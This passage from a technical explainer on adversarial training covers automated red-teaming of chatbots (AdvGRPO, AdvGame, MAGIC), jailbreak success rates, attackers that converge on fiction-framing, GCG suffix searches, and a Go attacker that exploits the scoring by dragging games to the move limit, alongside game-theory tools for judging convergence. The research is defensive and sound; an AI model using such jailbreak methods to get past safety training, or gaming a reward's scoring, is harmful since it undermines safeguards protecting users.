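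Tseng and colleagues suspect that the three attackers got stuck refining the first approach that worked a little. The sixth and eighth attackers also had short turns. The researchers say they are guessing that the attackers got stuck, because these defenders may have been somewhat harder to attack, meaning that a successful attack took more training to find. The ninth attacker's wins do not rule that out, but they show that the three defenders were not safe.

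Other runs also suggest that an attacker's starting point and the strategies it learns early limit what it learns later. The fresh attacker still used a strategy similar to its starting checkpoint's, and its progress leveled off even though the ninth attacker had a stronger attack against the same defender. An attacker that started from KataGo's own network, which is far better at ordinary Go, made no progress in 50 million training steps.

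A stuck attacker also wastes the defender's next turn. The ninth defender was already winning 97% of its training games at the start because it was training against the weak eighth attacker. Tseng and colleagues doubt that training against such weak attackers teaches the defender much.

It is hard to tell a stuck attacker from one that is about to improve. The original attacker made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search. In iteration 7, the researchers planned to stop at 200 million training steps, but the win rate began to climb faster at around 190 million, so they extended the run to 372 million. With a slightly smaller budget, they would have stopped just before the improvement.

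An attacker's lack of progress is sometimes due to the training schedule. In iteration 4, the researchers moved the attacker directly to a defender with 64 visits, and it won only 3% of games and showed no sign of improvement. It did better when they restarted the schedule at 4 visits. Before ending the attacker's turn for lack of progress, developers can try an easier version of the defender, which takes much less compute than another full iteration.

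### Restarting the attacker or repeatedly patching the defender

When an attacker stalls, developers can also start a new one from an earlier checkpoint. In the Go study, the new attacker won more than 60% of games against the final defender at 256 visits after about 500 GPU-days of training. The fifth attacker had trained for 862 GPU-days without getting past 32 visits. The two faced different defenders, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that restarting can take less compute than continuing to train a stalled attacker.

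Restarts can also uncover different kinds of weakness. Tseng and colleagues trained another attacker from the same early checkpoint, this time against the December 2023 version of KataGo. It learned to make KataGo give away two stones for no benefit in a position where the rules then prevented KataGo from recapturing. This "gift attack" did not involve rings of stones and won 91% of games at 512 visits.

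However, both of these restarted attackers were much less effective against deeper search. The ninth attacker, which had built on all the previous ones, still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. The starting checkpoint cannot fully explain this difference, because a third test attacker began from the fully trained original and its win rate still fell from 91% at 512 visits to 5% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues suggest that total compute, the training schedule and chance may all have contributed.

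They used the fresh attackers only to test the finished defender. A developer could also train a fresh attacker whenever the main one stalls. If the new attacker succeeds, the old one was stuck, and the defender gets a new kind of attack to train on. If both fail, the developer has learned less, because both attackers may be stuck.

KataGo's developer patched the program repeatedly during its ordinary training instead of alternating between training an attacker and training the defender. From December 2022, 0.08% of its practice games, and later a few tenths of a percent, started from positions that showed the cyclic attack. The developer added more positions as people found new variants.

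The patches worked against known attacks. After the developer added positions from two new attackers in February 2024, one attacker's success rate fell from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits, and the gift attacker's fell from 91% to zero at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained an older cyclic attacker against the patched program for 293 GPU-days. After this training, the attacker won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

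One of these attackers also provides some evidence on whether an attacker should train against a fixed opponent. It trained for 1,098 GPU-days over several months, and the researchers kept switching it to the latest version of KataGo. It won 27% of games against the December 2023 version at 65,536 visits. The attacker that trained for 293 GPU-days against a single later version won 35% against the same opponent. This favors training against a fixed opponent, but there was only one run of each kind, and the researchers think the first attacker may also have found a worse attack by chance.

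### When the attacker trains for too long

An attacker can also keep winning while its attacks become more and more alike, as Tava observed. Each of the 12 rounds in that experiment trained the attacker twice and the defender once, and the attacker earned reward only for success.

To measure variety, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 harmful goals. A separate model converted each attack into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For goal $b$ after $u$ attacker updates, $d_b(u)$ is the average cosine distance between pairs of these vectors, which is larger when the attacks differ more in meaning. Diversity retention compares this spread with that of the untrained attacker:

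$$\text{diversity retention}(u)=\frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}$$

A diversity retention of 1 means the attacks are as varied as they were at the start. In the second of three runs, the average distance fell from 0.228 to 0.137 over 24 attacker updates, so diversity retention was $0.137/0.228\approx 0.60$.

Before training, Tava set two conditions for concluding that the attacks had narrowed. The entire 95% confidence interval had to be below 0.75, and the attacker had to remain effective. The table shows the three scheduled checks. Success is the share of goals for which the first attack worked against the original, untrained defender.

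| Run | Measure | Round 4 | Round 8 | Round 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Diversity retention | 1.08 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 1 | Attack success | 42% | 92% | 85% |
| 2 | Diversity retention | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| 2 | Attack success | 4% | 38% | 58% |
| 3 | Diversity retention | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 3 | Attack success | 35% | 58% | 77% |

None of the six checks at rounds 4 and 8 met the standard, so they did not establish narrowing. The closest was run 1 at round 8, where the upper end of the interval was 0.754. All three runs met the standard at round 12. Success had fallen by two goals out of 26 in run 1 and was still rising in the other two.

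In run 1, variety rose to 1.41 after the first update and stayed above 1 for eight updates. It later dropped to 0.66, then recovered to 0.83 two updates after that. A developer who stopped training the attacker at the first low reading could have been reacting to a temporary dip.

The same fluctuations probably make the final intervals too optimistic. Tava decided to stop after seeing that the intervals for all three runs were below 0.75 at update 22, which makes it more likely that the final figures reflect a temporary low.

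Tava collected new attacks for the final check, but they came from the same attackers and covered the same goals. Between 47% and 74% of the texts were identical to ones from the previous checkpoint. The upper ends of the final intervals were 0.05 to 0.07 below the threshold, which is about as much as the measure typically changed between consecutive checkpoints. There is therefore strong evidence that variety fell, but weaker evidence that it fell by at least a quarter.

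Another complication is that the attacks grew longer during training, and longer attacks tend to have smaller distances between them. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, diversity retention at the final check was 0.68 to 0.72, and all three intervals extended above 0.75.

The share of successful attacks framed as fiction or a hypothetical scenario also rose, from 14% in the first three updates to 63% in the last three. Run 1 ended with 79% of its successful attacks in this category, while run 3's were spread over four categories. The two runs had nearly the same diversity retention, so a developer can't tell from that metric alone which attacks are disappearing.

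This attacker's output narrowed over 12 rounds, but the experiment had no comparison run with a frozen defender or a different turn length, so it doesn't show whether shorter turns would have prevented the narrowing.

### Attempts to restore variety

Tava was reproducing a problem that Bullwinkel and colleagues had reported with their method, AdvGRPO. AdvGRPO trains both the attacker and the defender with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several outputs for the same goal and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Once one framing succeeds reliably, the attacker gains nothing by trying another.

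Bullwinkel and colleagues responded partly by stopping early, keeping the version of the defender from when the attacker's reward began to level off. They thought that neither model would improve after that and that the defender might overfit to the attacker's few tricks. The Go results are a reason for caution about this rule, since an attacker's reward can also level off because the attacker is stuck.

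They also tried two ways of keeping the attacker's output varied. The first added a reward for entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. The reward's strength was hard to set. At one setting, the average distance in meaning between attacks rose slightly, from 0.30 to 0.34, but the success rate fell from 84% to 73%. At a setting 50% higher, the output became incoherent.

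The second method adjusted how much each token contributed to training so that entropy stayed steady. It left the success rate and the variety in meaning essentially unchanged. The attacker still presented almost every request as research for a thriller or crime novel.

Both methods worked on individual tokens, so they could change an attack's wording without changing its strategy. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest, but did not test, rewarding strategies that differ from earlier ones, giving the attacker several sets of instructions, or adding jailbreaks from other sources to the defender's training.

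### Short turns, long turns and no turns

Bullwinkel and colleagues compared AdvGRPO's ten-step turns with switching after every step, using three runs of each. The average attack success rate on "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks was 28.2% with one-step turns and 22.9% with ten-step turns. This is only weak evidence for the longer turns, because results within each group had a standard deviation of about six points and the averages were identical on one of the other three safety tests.

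The attacker's initial skill may matter more. When the attacker started without prior training, the average success rate of another set of jailbreaks, WildJailbreak, rose from 21.8% to 32.1%, though results varied widely between runs. Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that blocking weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones, so an untrained attacker soon falls behind. Almost all its attacks then fail, leaving the defender little to learn from.

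*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) argues that alternating between training the attacker and training the defender is inefficient and potentially unstable. Its method, AdvGame, updates both models at every step. Each run ended after 48 hours or 1,000 steps, whichever came first.

AdvGame still needed to keep the two opponents from changing too abruptly. It generated the attacks and answers used for training with a moving average of each model's recent parameters, which changes more slowly than the model itself. When Paulus and colleagues removed the averaging, attack success rose from 4.7% to 19.9% on the HarmBench set of harmful requests and from 8.5% to 49.5% on WildJailbreak. The averaging may partly serve the same purpose as freezing an opponent in other methods.

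In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) train the defender for a set number of steps against a fixed attacker, then train the attacker for a set number of steps against the new defender. They treat each block of training as an approximation to a best response. They show in theory that a defender that gave the best possible answer to every prompt would never answer unsafely, provided a safe refusal were always available. They acknowledge that finding such a defender exactly is generally infeasible for a large language model.

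Both teams tested whether the attacker needs to keep learning, and their results point in different directions.

| Method | Attacker during training | Attack success on WildJailbreak | Harmless XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGame | Learning | 8.5% | 81.2% |
| AdvGame | Fixed | 16.6% | Not compared here |
| MAGIC | Learning | 19.8% | 94.5% |
| MAGIC | Fixed | 12.7% | 81.2% |

With AdvGame, keeping the attacker fixed made the defender less safe. With MAGIC, it made the defender block more attacks but also refuse many more harmless requests. AdvGame's fixed attacker had learned only to write in the required format, whereas MAGIC's had already trained on thousands of attacks that used 20 rewriting strategies. A skilled fixed attacker may be enough to teach refusal, while one that keeps learning may help the defender tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

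The difference between AdvGame's and AdvGRPO's results is weak evidence on whether to update the attacker and defender simultaneously or in turns. Bullwinkel and colleagues list an attack success rate on WildJailbreak of 8.5% for AdvGame, which updates both simultaneously, and 21.2% for their own best AdvGRPO defender. But AdvGame, unlike AdvGRPO, had trained on harmful requests from the WildJailbreak collection. The two teams also scored answers differently. For the same unmodified starting model, one team measured an attack success rate of 18.8% on HarmBench and the other measured 31.6%.

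All three methods remained vulnerable to some attacks from outside their own training. Wen and colleagues report that MAGIC's attacker and defender gradually reached a stable balance, which they checked by playing versions from different stages against each other. Stability between two models trained together does not guarantee safety against other attackers. AutoDAN-Turbo, a separate automated attack, still succeeded on 54.7% of HarmBench requests, down from 75% for the original model.

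Some developers restart the defender instead of the attacker. Paulus and colleagues describe a 2025 method, *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, that alternates between training the attacker and the defender for two iterations and retrains the defender from scratch each time. A new defender keeps no learned behavior from training against an outdated attacker, but it has to relearn how to resist the older attacks.

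### What to record each round

The attack success rate alone doesn't show whether the defender is strong or the attacker is stuck, or whether a successful attacker is skilled or only repetitive. Five measurements, most of them adapted from Tava's checks, help separate these cases.

| Measurement | How to take it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success | Test against both the current defender and the original one | Success is flat against both |
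| Diversity | Compare attacks on the same goal with those of the untrained attacker | A decline lasts for several checkpoints |
| Coverage | Count the goals for which the attacker produces usable attacks | Coverage falls below 90% |
| Invalid attacks | Count outputs that are not real attempts | More than 5% are invalid |
| Over-refusal | Give the defender a fixed set of harmless requests | Refusals rise by more than five percentage points |

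The original defender never changes, so it provides a fixed baseline for measuring the attacker's progress. If the attacker's success rate falls against the current defender but keeps rising against the original, both are improving, and the defender is improving faster. If neither rate changes, the attacker may be stuck, and it is worth trying an easier opponent or a restart before attributing the result to a strong defender.

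Developers also need a success measure that can still rise. In Tava's experiment, the share of goals on which at least one of eight attacks worked reached 100% in every run, so it could no longer show improvement. The first attack still worked on only 58% to 81% of goals. If the defender's search is adjustable, as KataGo's is, developers should test several search settings, because an attack that wins at 512 visits may almost never win at 4,096.

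With GRPO, developers can also record how many groups of attacks contain both successes and failures. If every attack on a goal gets the same reward, the attacker learns nothing from that goal. In Tava's runs, the share of groups that provided a learning signal rose from 39% to 89%. If that share fell toward zero, further training in the same turn would be pointless. Under Tava's rules, a run ended after six consecutive attempts with too little signal.

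Counting invalid attacks can reveal that an attacker is exploiting the scoring instead of the defender. Tava excluded messages that were too short, too long or themselves refusals. In Go, the attacker that later found the gift attack learned to drag games out to the move limit, where the program scored the unfinished position. Tseng and colleagues began counting these games as losses, which reduced their share from 59% to 22%. A larger penalty reduced it to zero.

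The test for over-refusal should be large enough to detect the change that matters. Tava used 56 harmless requests, so each additional refusal raised the refusal rate by 1.8 percentage points, and a limit of five points allowed only two more refusals. In Go, the equivalent check is a match against the original program, which would have shown during training how much the hardening was reducing general strength.

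Finally, developers should record why each turn ended. In the Go experiment, the third attacker's turn ended because it reached its target win rate, and the sixth's ended because it used up its budget. The two turns would look the same in a list of completed iterations, even though only the third attacker had shown that its defender still had a weakness to fix.

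## How to tell whether attacker and defender have settled

When a model trains on fixed data, a loss that has stopped falling usually means the model has learned most of what it will learn. A flat curve means much less when two models train against each other, because each model's results also depend on its opponent. The two may have stalled, they may be improving at the same pace, or they may be cycling, each losing an old skill whenever it learns a new one. A win rate can also flatten because one side has won outright, as the critic did when Kenton and colleagues ran debates without a word limit.

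In game theory, two players have settled when they reach a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy.

### A game that circles its solution

A very simple game shows how training can miss an equilibrium. One player chooses a number $x$ and tries to make the product $xy$ small, and the other chooses $y$ and tries to make it large:

$$f(x,y)=xy$$

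The only equilibrium is $x=y=0$. If $y$ were above zero, the first player could gain by lowering $x$, and if $x$ were above zero, the second could gain by raising $y$.

Suppose that both players learn by gradient steps of size $\eta$. The slope of $xy$ is $y$ in the $x$ direction and $x$ in the $y$ direction, so if they move at the same time, the updates are

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-\eta y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+\eta x_t .$$

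Squaring both equations and adding them gives

$$x_{t+1}^2+y_{t+1}^2=(1+\eta^2)\,(x_t^2+y_t^2).$$

Every step therefore takes the pair farther from the equilibrium. With $\eta=0.1$ and a starting distance of 1, the distance after 100 steps is $\sqrt{1.01^{100}}\approx 1.64$. Smaller steps slow the outward spiral but do not stop it.

If the players take turns, $y$ responds to the new value of $x$ instead of the old one. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) proves that the pair then stays within a bounded distance of the equilibrium but never converges to it. The paper also analyzes extrapolation, in which each player updates using the gradient from one step ahead. The table shows all three methods starting from $x=1$, $y=0$ with steps of 0.1.

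| Method | Distance after 100 steps | Long-run behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous steps | 1.64 | Spirals outward |
| Alternating steps | 1.02 | Circles at a distance of 0.98 to 1.03 |
| Simultaneous steps with extrapolation | 0.61 | Spirals inward |

With alternating steps, each lap around the equilibrium takes about 63 steps. The product $xy$ swings between roughly −0.5 and 0.5, but its average over a lap is close to its equilibrium value of zero. A developer who plotted a smoothed loss would therefore see a flat line at almost exactly the equilibrium value, even though the players were no closer to settling than at the start.

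When the players alternate, their average position approaches the equilibrium and is within about 0.02 of zero after 1,000 steps. Nan, Iyengar and colleagues (2025) proved a similar result in *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games*, for games in which each player chooses probabilities over a finite list of options. If some equilibrium uses every option, the error of the averaged strategies shrinks in proportion to $1/T$, where $T$ is the number of steps. According to *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021), people who train GANs already mostly use alternating updates. But these guarantees do not carry over to neural networks, because averaging the parameters of two networks does not average their behavior.

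### What can go wrong in GAN training

GANs are the best-studied case of two neural networks that may never settle. The objective that Goodfellow and colleagues proposed is

$$\min_G\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[\log D(x)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\big(1-D(G(z))\big)\big].$$

Here $x$ is a real image, $z$ is a random input and $G(z)$ is the image the generator makes from $z$. The discriminator's output $D$ is its estimated probability that an image is real, so the objective is highest when real images get high estimates and generated images get low ones.

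Against a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator is

$$D^*(x)=\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_g(x)},$$

where $p_{\text{data}}$ and $p_g$ are the probability densities of real and generated images. If the two distributions match, $D^*$ is ½ everywhere and the objective equals $-\log 4\approx -1.39$. Developers cannot use this number as a stopping threshold, because a discriminator that has learned nothing and answers ½ to every image produces the same value, however bad the generator is.

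Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the generated distribution converges to the real one if the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step and the updates change the generator's distribution directly. In practice, the discriminator gets only $k$ steps for each generator step and the updates change network parameters, so the proof does not apply. A 2026 survey, *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, still describes the standard training techniques as practical methods, "not exact saddle solvers".

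Developers disagree about $k$, the number of discriminator steps per generator step. *On the distance between two neural networks and the stability of learning* (2020) cites systems that used 2 and 5 instead of the original 1. In *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), Goodfellow favored one step for each player and wrote that extra discriminator steps usually bring no clear improvement.

If the discriminator trains too far ahead of the generator, the generator can be left with almost nothing to learn from. Early generated images look so unlike real ones that the discriminator rejects them with near certainty, and $\log(1-D(G(z)))$ becomes almost flat. The usual fix is to have the generator maximize $\log D(G(z))$ instead. If the discriminator gives an image a 1% chance of being real, the gradient with respect to its raw score (before conversion to a probability) has size 0.01 under the original objective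 and 0.99 under the new one. With this change, Goodfellow sees no need to hold the discriminator back.

Too little discriminator training causes a different failure, mode collapse, in which the generator narrows to a few kinds of output. If the discriminator stays the same, the generator does best by producing, for every random input, the image the discriminator rates as most realistic. Complete collapse is rare, but Goodfellow describes partial collapse as common. For example, a generator may produce many views of the same dog. In one demonstration, the real data formed several clusters, but the generator produced only one at a time and moved to another whenever the discriminator learned to reject the current one, much as $x$ and $y$ keep changing in response to each other in the simple game.

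One remedy is the unrolled GAN, which trains the generator against the discriminator's next few updates as well as its current state. Goodfellow reports that looking ahead ten steps or fewer noticeably reduced the problem, even though training a discriminator to its optimum takes tens of thousands of steps.

### How GAN developers decide when to stop

Since GAN developers can learn so little from the losses, they usually judge the images. The best-known score is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). To compute it, developers pass real and generated images through a pretrained classifier and compare the statistics of the resulting features. A lower score is better. Developers commonly train until FID stops falling, and in some runs it rises again if training continues.

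This is a plateau rule, and no particular FID value marks the end of training. Sidheekh, Aimen and colleagues point out in *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training* (2020) that the best achievable score depends on the dataset. FID also works only for images and assumes that the features follow a normal distribution. An older measure, the Inception Score, does not statistically compare generated images with real ones, so it can miss mode collapse.

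FID measures how good the generator is by comparing its images with real ones. It doesn't measure whether the generator and discriminator have settled, but it is enough for most GAN developers because they keep the generator and discard the discriminator. Developers of a red-teamed chatbot have no equivalent measure because they have no complete set of attacks to test the defender against.

### Whether there is an equilibrium to find

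A generator $G^*$ and a discriminator $D^*$ are in equilibrium if, for every other $G$ and $D$,

$$V(G^*,D)\le V(G^*,D^*)\le V(G,D^*),$$

where $V$ is the GAN objective. If some available generator can reproduce the data distribution exactly, such a pair exists. Real generators often cannot, partly because developers restrict them to keep training stable.

Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, proved that there may be no equilibrium when the generator cannot match the data exactly. Suppose the real data follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, and the generator can center its output anywhere but cannot give it a standard deviation above 1. Its closest match to the data has the same center and a standard deviation of 1. The best discriminator against that generator classifies extreme values as real, because they are far more common in the data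 than in the generator's output. The generator can then gain by shifting its output to one side, after which the discriminator's strategy is no longer the best one. No pair of strategies is stable in this example, either for the original GAN or for the main variants that Farnia and Ozdaglar studied. An imperfect generator does not always prevent an equilibrium, since two of the variants have one when the data are narrower than anything the generator can produce.

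Farnia and Ozdaglar also tested whether successful GANs end up at an equilibrium. They trained three standard types of GAN on handwritten digits and on celebrity faces for 200,000 generator steps, then froze each discriminator and trained the generator for another 10,000. At an equilibrium, the generator could not have improved its objective. In all six runs the objective improved rapidly, and the images lost all their quality. These GANs made good images without reaching an equilibrium. *On the Nash equilibrium of moment-matching GANs for stationary Gaussian processes* (2022) calls the reason for this an open problem.

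Two players can have an equilibrium even when no single pair of networks is stable, if each may choose at random among several networks. In rock-paper-scissors, no single move is stable, but it is an equilibrium for both players to choose each move at random a third of the time. Oliehoek, Savani and colleagues (2018) apply this idea to GANs in *Beyond Local Nash Equilibria for Adversarial Networks*. Computers store parameters with limited precision, so the number of possible networks of a given size is finite, and every finite game has an equilibrium in random mixtures. But the number of networks is so large that knowing an equilibrium exists doesn't make it practical to find.

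### Measuring the distance from equilibrium

The duality gap measures how far a pair of players is from equilibrium. Let $V(a,d)$ be the success rate of attacker $a$ against defender $d$. Then

$$\text{Gap}(a,d)=\max_{a'}V(a',d)-\min_{d'}V(a,d').$$

The duality gap is the success rate of the best possible attacker against the current defender, minus the success rate of the current attacker against the best possible defender. It is never negative and is zero only at an equilibrium.

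Exploitability applies the same idea to one player. If $v^*$ is the success rate at equilibrium, the two exploitabilities are

$$E(d)=\max_{a'}V(a',d)-v^*,\qquad E(a)=v^*-\min_{d'}V(a,d'),$$

and they add up to the gap. For example, suppose that the current attacker succeeds 20% of the time, the best attacker would succeed 50% of the time, and the best defender would hold the current attacker to 5%. The gap is 45 percentage points. If the equilibrium rate is 30%, the defender's exploitability is 20 points and the attacker's is 25.

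In the game $f(x,y)=xy$, the players' circling is visible in the gap, though it was hidden in the loss. If $x$ and $y$ must stay between −2 and 2, the gap is $2|x|+2|y|$. While the players circle with alternating steps, the gap stays between 2.0 and 2.9 instead of approaching zero.

For neural networks, nobody can compute the two best responses exactly. A common estimate copies both players and trains each copy for a limited number of steps against the other player's frozen original. If these searches produce an attacker $\hat a$ and a defender $\hat d$, then

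$$V(\hat a,d)-V(a,\hat d)\;\le\;\text{Gap}(a,d).$$

The search may miss the best attacker, so its estimate of the first term is either too low or exactly right. It may also miss the best defender, which would make its estimate of the second term too high. Either error makes the gap look smaller than it is.

In the simple game at $x=1$, $y=0$, the true gap is 2. Five gradient steps of 0.1 move the second player's copy from 0 to 0.5, while the first player's copy stays where it is because its gradient is zero, so the estimated gap is 0.5. With 20 steps, the second player's copy reaches the limit of 2 and the estimate is correct.

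More steps do not always help. Sidheekh and colleagues show that a search can fail completely if it starts from the current player, as it does in *Generative Minimization Networks* (2021). The player may be at a point where the slope is zero even though a small move would let it improve. A gradient search that starts there never moves, so the estimated gap is zero however large the true gap is. GANs have many such points. Sidheekh and colleagues therefore add a little random noise to the starting parameters so that the search can move away from such a point. On small artificial datasets, the estimates with and without added noise both settled near zero when training converged. Random error can push either estimate slightly below zero, although the true gap cannot be negative.

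A large duality gap is not always a reason to keep training. *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (2021) objects that the measure assumes GANs converge to Nash equilibria, but the GANs that Farnia and Ozdaglar tested did not. Developers who will release only the defender can ignore the attacker's exploitability and estimate only $\max_{a'}V(a',d)$, the value the strongest attacker could achieve against that defender.

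### Adding best responses until neither side improves

The double oracle algorithm makes the search for best responses part of training. Instead of keeping only the latest attacker and defender, it keeps a growing list of each:

1. Start with one or a few strategies for each player.
2. Play every listed attacker against every listed defender and record the results in a table.
3. Find the equilibrium of that small game, which may be a random mixture of strategies on each side.
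4. For each player, find the best response to the opponent's mixture among all possible strategies, including those not yet listed.
5. If neither response improves on the current result, stop. Otherwise, add the new strategies and return to step 2.

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose both lists start with only rock. The best response is paper, so the algorithm adds it. In the two-move game, the equilibrium is for both players to choose paper. The best response to that is scissors, so the algorithm adds scissors. With all three moves listed, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. No move beats that mixture, so the algorithm stops. A player that trained only against the latest opponent would cycle through rock, paper and scissors indefinitely.

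If the game is finite and the best responses are exact, the algorithm always stops, though in the worst case only after listing every strategy. It ends at an equilibrium of the whole game, so no attacker, listed or not, can exceed the equilibrium success rate against the defender's mixture.

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) extends the method to games with too many strategies to search exactly. It trains each new response with reinforcement learning and fills in the table by playing sample games. Developers can also choose how to weight the listed opponents during training, with the equilibrium mixture as one option. For a related purpose, OpenAI trained the attacker in *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) against many defenders at once so that it would not overfit to one.

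Oliehoek and colleagues analyzed the stopping condition when responses are only approximate. Their version for GANs adds the payoffs of the two new responses against the current mixtures and stops when the sum is zero or less. That sum estimates the duality gap, so it tends to be too low for the reasons above. If every search comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible payoff, neither player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ when the algorithm stops, and the true gap is at most $2\varepsilon$.

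Nobody knows $\varepsilon$ for a neural attacker, so in practice, when the algorithm stops, we learn only that one more search of the same kind and size failed for both the attacker and the defender. In the Go experiment, three of the nine attackers did poorly against defenders that a later attacker beat. A double oracle run that relied on searches like the ones that produced those three attackers could have stopped with a weak defender.

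Stopping before the algorithm finishes is risky. Each round protects the defender against more strategies, but Oliehoek and colleagues note that the defender's worst case can still get worse from one round to the next, because an undiscovered attack may work better against the new mixture than the old one.

The finished defender may also be a mixture of several models, which is awkward to release. If a chatbot service chose one of five defenders at random for each conversation, an attacker that needed only one success could keep opening new conversations until it drew the defender it knew how to beat. The equilibrium guarantee covers only the average over those draws.

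### Testing saved checkpoints against each other

Developers can use the payoff table without adopting the whole algorithm. If they save the attacker and defender from every round, they can run cross-play, which tests each attacker against every defender, including those it was never trained against.

The two invented examples below show attack success rates. Each attacker trained against the defender with the same number, and each defender after the first trained against the previous attacker. For instance, D2 trained against A1, and A2 trained against D2.

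*Example 1: both sides are making progress*

| | D1 | D2 | D3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 60% | 15% | 10% |
| **A2** | 70% | 60% | 20% |
| **A3** | 75% | 70% | 60% |

*Example 2: the two sides are cycling*

| | D1 | D2 | D3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 60% | 10% | 55% |
| **A2** | 15% | 60% | 10% |
| **A3** | 60% | 15% | 60% |

In both examples, a training log of each attacker's final success rate would show 60%, 60% and 60%. Testing each new defender against the attacker it had just trained on would not distinguish the two examples either. Those attackers succeed 15% and 20% of the time in the first example and 10% and 10% in the second, so the cycling defenders look slightly better.

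The difference appears in the other cells. In the first example, the success rate falls from left to right in each row, so later defenders resist old attacks better. It rises from top to bottom in each column, so later attackers are stronger against the same defender. In the second example, A1 succeeds 60% of the time against D1, 10% against D2 and 55% against D3, so D3 has lost most of the resistance that D2 had learned. A3 also does badly against D2, which suggests it rediscovered A1's method instead of building on A2's.

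A developer who sees the second pattern should put the old attacks back into the defender's training data before running more rounds. If the rates barely change along any row or column, neither side is learning, and a longer run with the same settings is unlikely to help.

Detecting small differences takes many attempts. With 100 attempts per cell, the difference between 60% and 70% has a standard error of nearly 7 points, so it could easily be chance. With 400 attempts, the standard error is about 3.4 points. Checkpoint spacing also matters. In the alternating version of the game $f(x,y)=xy$, a developer who saved the players every 63 steps would see them at almost the same point on each lap and might conclude that they had stopped moving.

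The cross-play table from the Go experiment resembled the first example. Tseng and colleagues found that defenders kept beating earlier attackers, and that attackers did much better against earlier defenders than against later ones. There was little sign of cycling, yet the last defender still lost most of its 512-visit games to a new attacker.

Cross-play can miss such weaknesses because all the attackers in the table come from one line of training and may all fail to find them. The second part of the test is therefore to train a new attacker against the final defender from a different starting point, without the attacks that the main attacker learned. Its budget should be at least enough for the longest search that succeeded during training. If the new attacker succeeds, its success rate is a lower bound on the best attacker's success rate. If it fails, developers should record its starting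 point and budget with the result, and try a second starting point if resources allow.

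## How to divide compute between attack and defense

Every search step, restart and round of training uses compute, so the compute budget is a stopping rule. It ends training at a predictable point, whether or not the defender is robust by then. Developers also have to divide the budget between attack and defense, because compute used to find attacks can't also be used to train the defender.

How much a larger compute budget would help depends on how quickly the compute needed for an attack rises as developers use more for defense. Small text classifiers provide the clearest measurements because researchers can train many of them at different sizes and count the compute used for both attack and defense.

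### How a fixed budget shapes training

Howe and colleagues used Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and newer Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion. The models learned up to six classification tasks: identifying spam, judging whether a film review is positive, picking the more helpful of two chatbot conversations, picking the more harmless of two, checking whether two passwords match, and comparing the lengths of two words.

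Before adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to fool. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million.

The researchers then gave each model size a similar amount of compute for adversarial training. The smallest model got 60 rounds, a model with a billion parameters got 8, and the largest got 5. Up to 800 of the 1,000 training examples in each round came from the pool of attacked examples, and sampling favored recent attacks and those that caused the highest loss.

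The main attack was GCG, a gradient-guided search for a hostile suffix. The search grew steadily from 8 steps to 64 over the planned rounds, because defenders soon learned to resist a search of constant length. With this kind of schedule, a run that ends early misses the longest searches as well as the remaining rounds. A defender that stopped halfway would have trained only on attacks of about 36 steps or fewer.

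Most of the compute went into the search. Each GCG step computes one gradient and tries 128 replacements, which takes about as much compute as running the model 131 times. Attacking a round's 200 new examples for 8 steps therefore takes about 210,000 model runs, while training on 1,000 examples takes the equivalent of about 3,000. By this rough count, the search used 70 times as much compute as the training at 8 steps and 560 times as much at 64. Reusing calculations for the unchanged part of the text would reduce both ratios.

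The defenders quickly became resistant to this attack. On several tasks, five rounds of training cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and later rounds brought it under 5%. Accuracy on clean text usually stayed the same or improved.

### What the offense-defense slope means

To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues plotted the compute that an attacker needed for a 2% success rate against the compute that the defender had used in adversarial training. Both axes are logarithmic, so a straight line with slope $s$ corresponds to

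$$A=c\,D^{s},$$

where $D$ is the compute for the whole adversarial training run, $A$ is the attack compute per input and $c$ is a constant. If the slope is 1, doubling the defender's compute doubles the compute that the attacker needs. The slopes were below 1 at every model size.

In the invented example below, the attacker initially needs 10 units of compute per input to reach the 2% success rate.

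| Defense compute | Attack compute needed if the slope is 1 | Attack compute needed if the slope is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 200 | 20 | 14 |
| 400 | 40 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |

Suppose both sides double their compute, the defender from 100 to 200 units and the attacker from 10 to 20. With a slope of 1, the attack success rate stays at 2%. With a slope of 0.5, the attacker needs only 14 units to maintain a 2% success rate and has 20, so the rate rises. The defender would need 400 units instead of 200 to bring it back to 2%.

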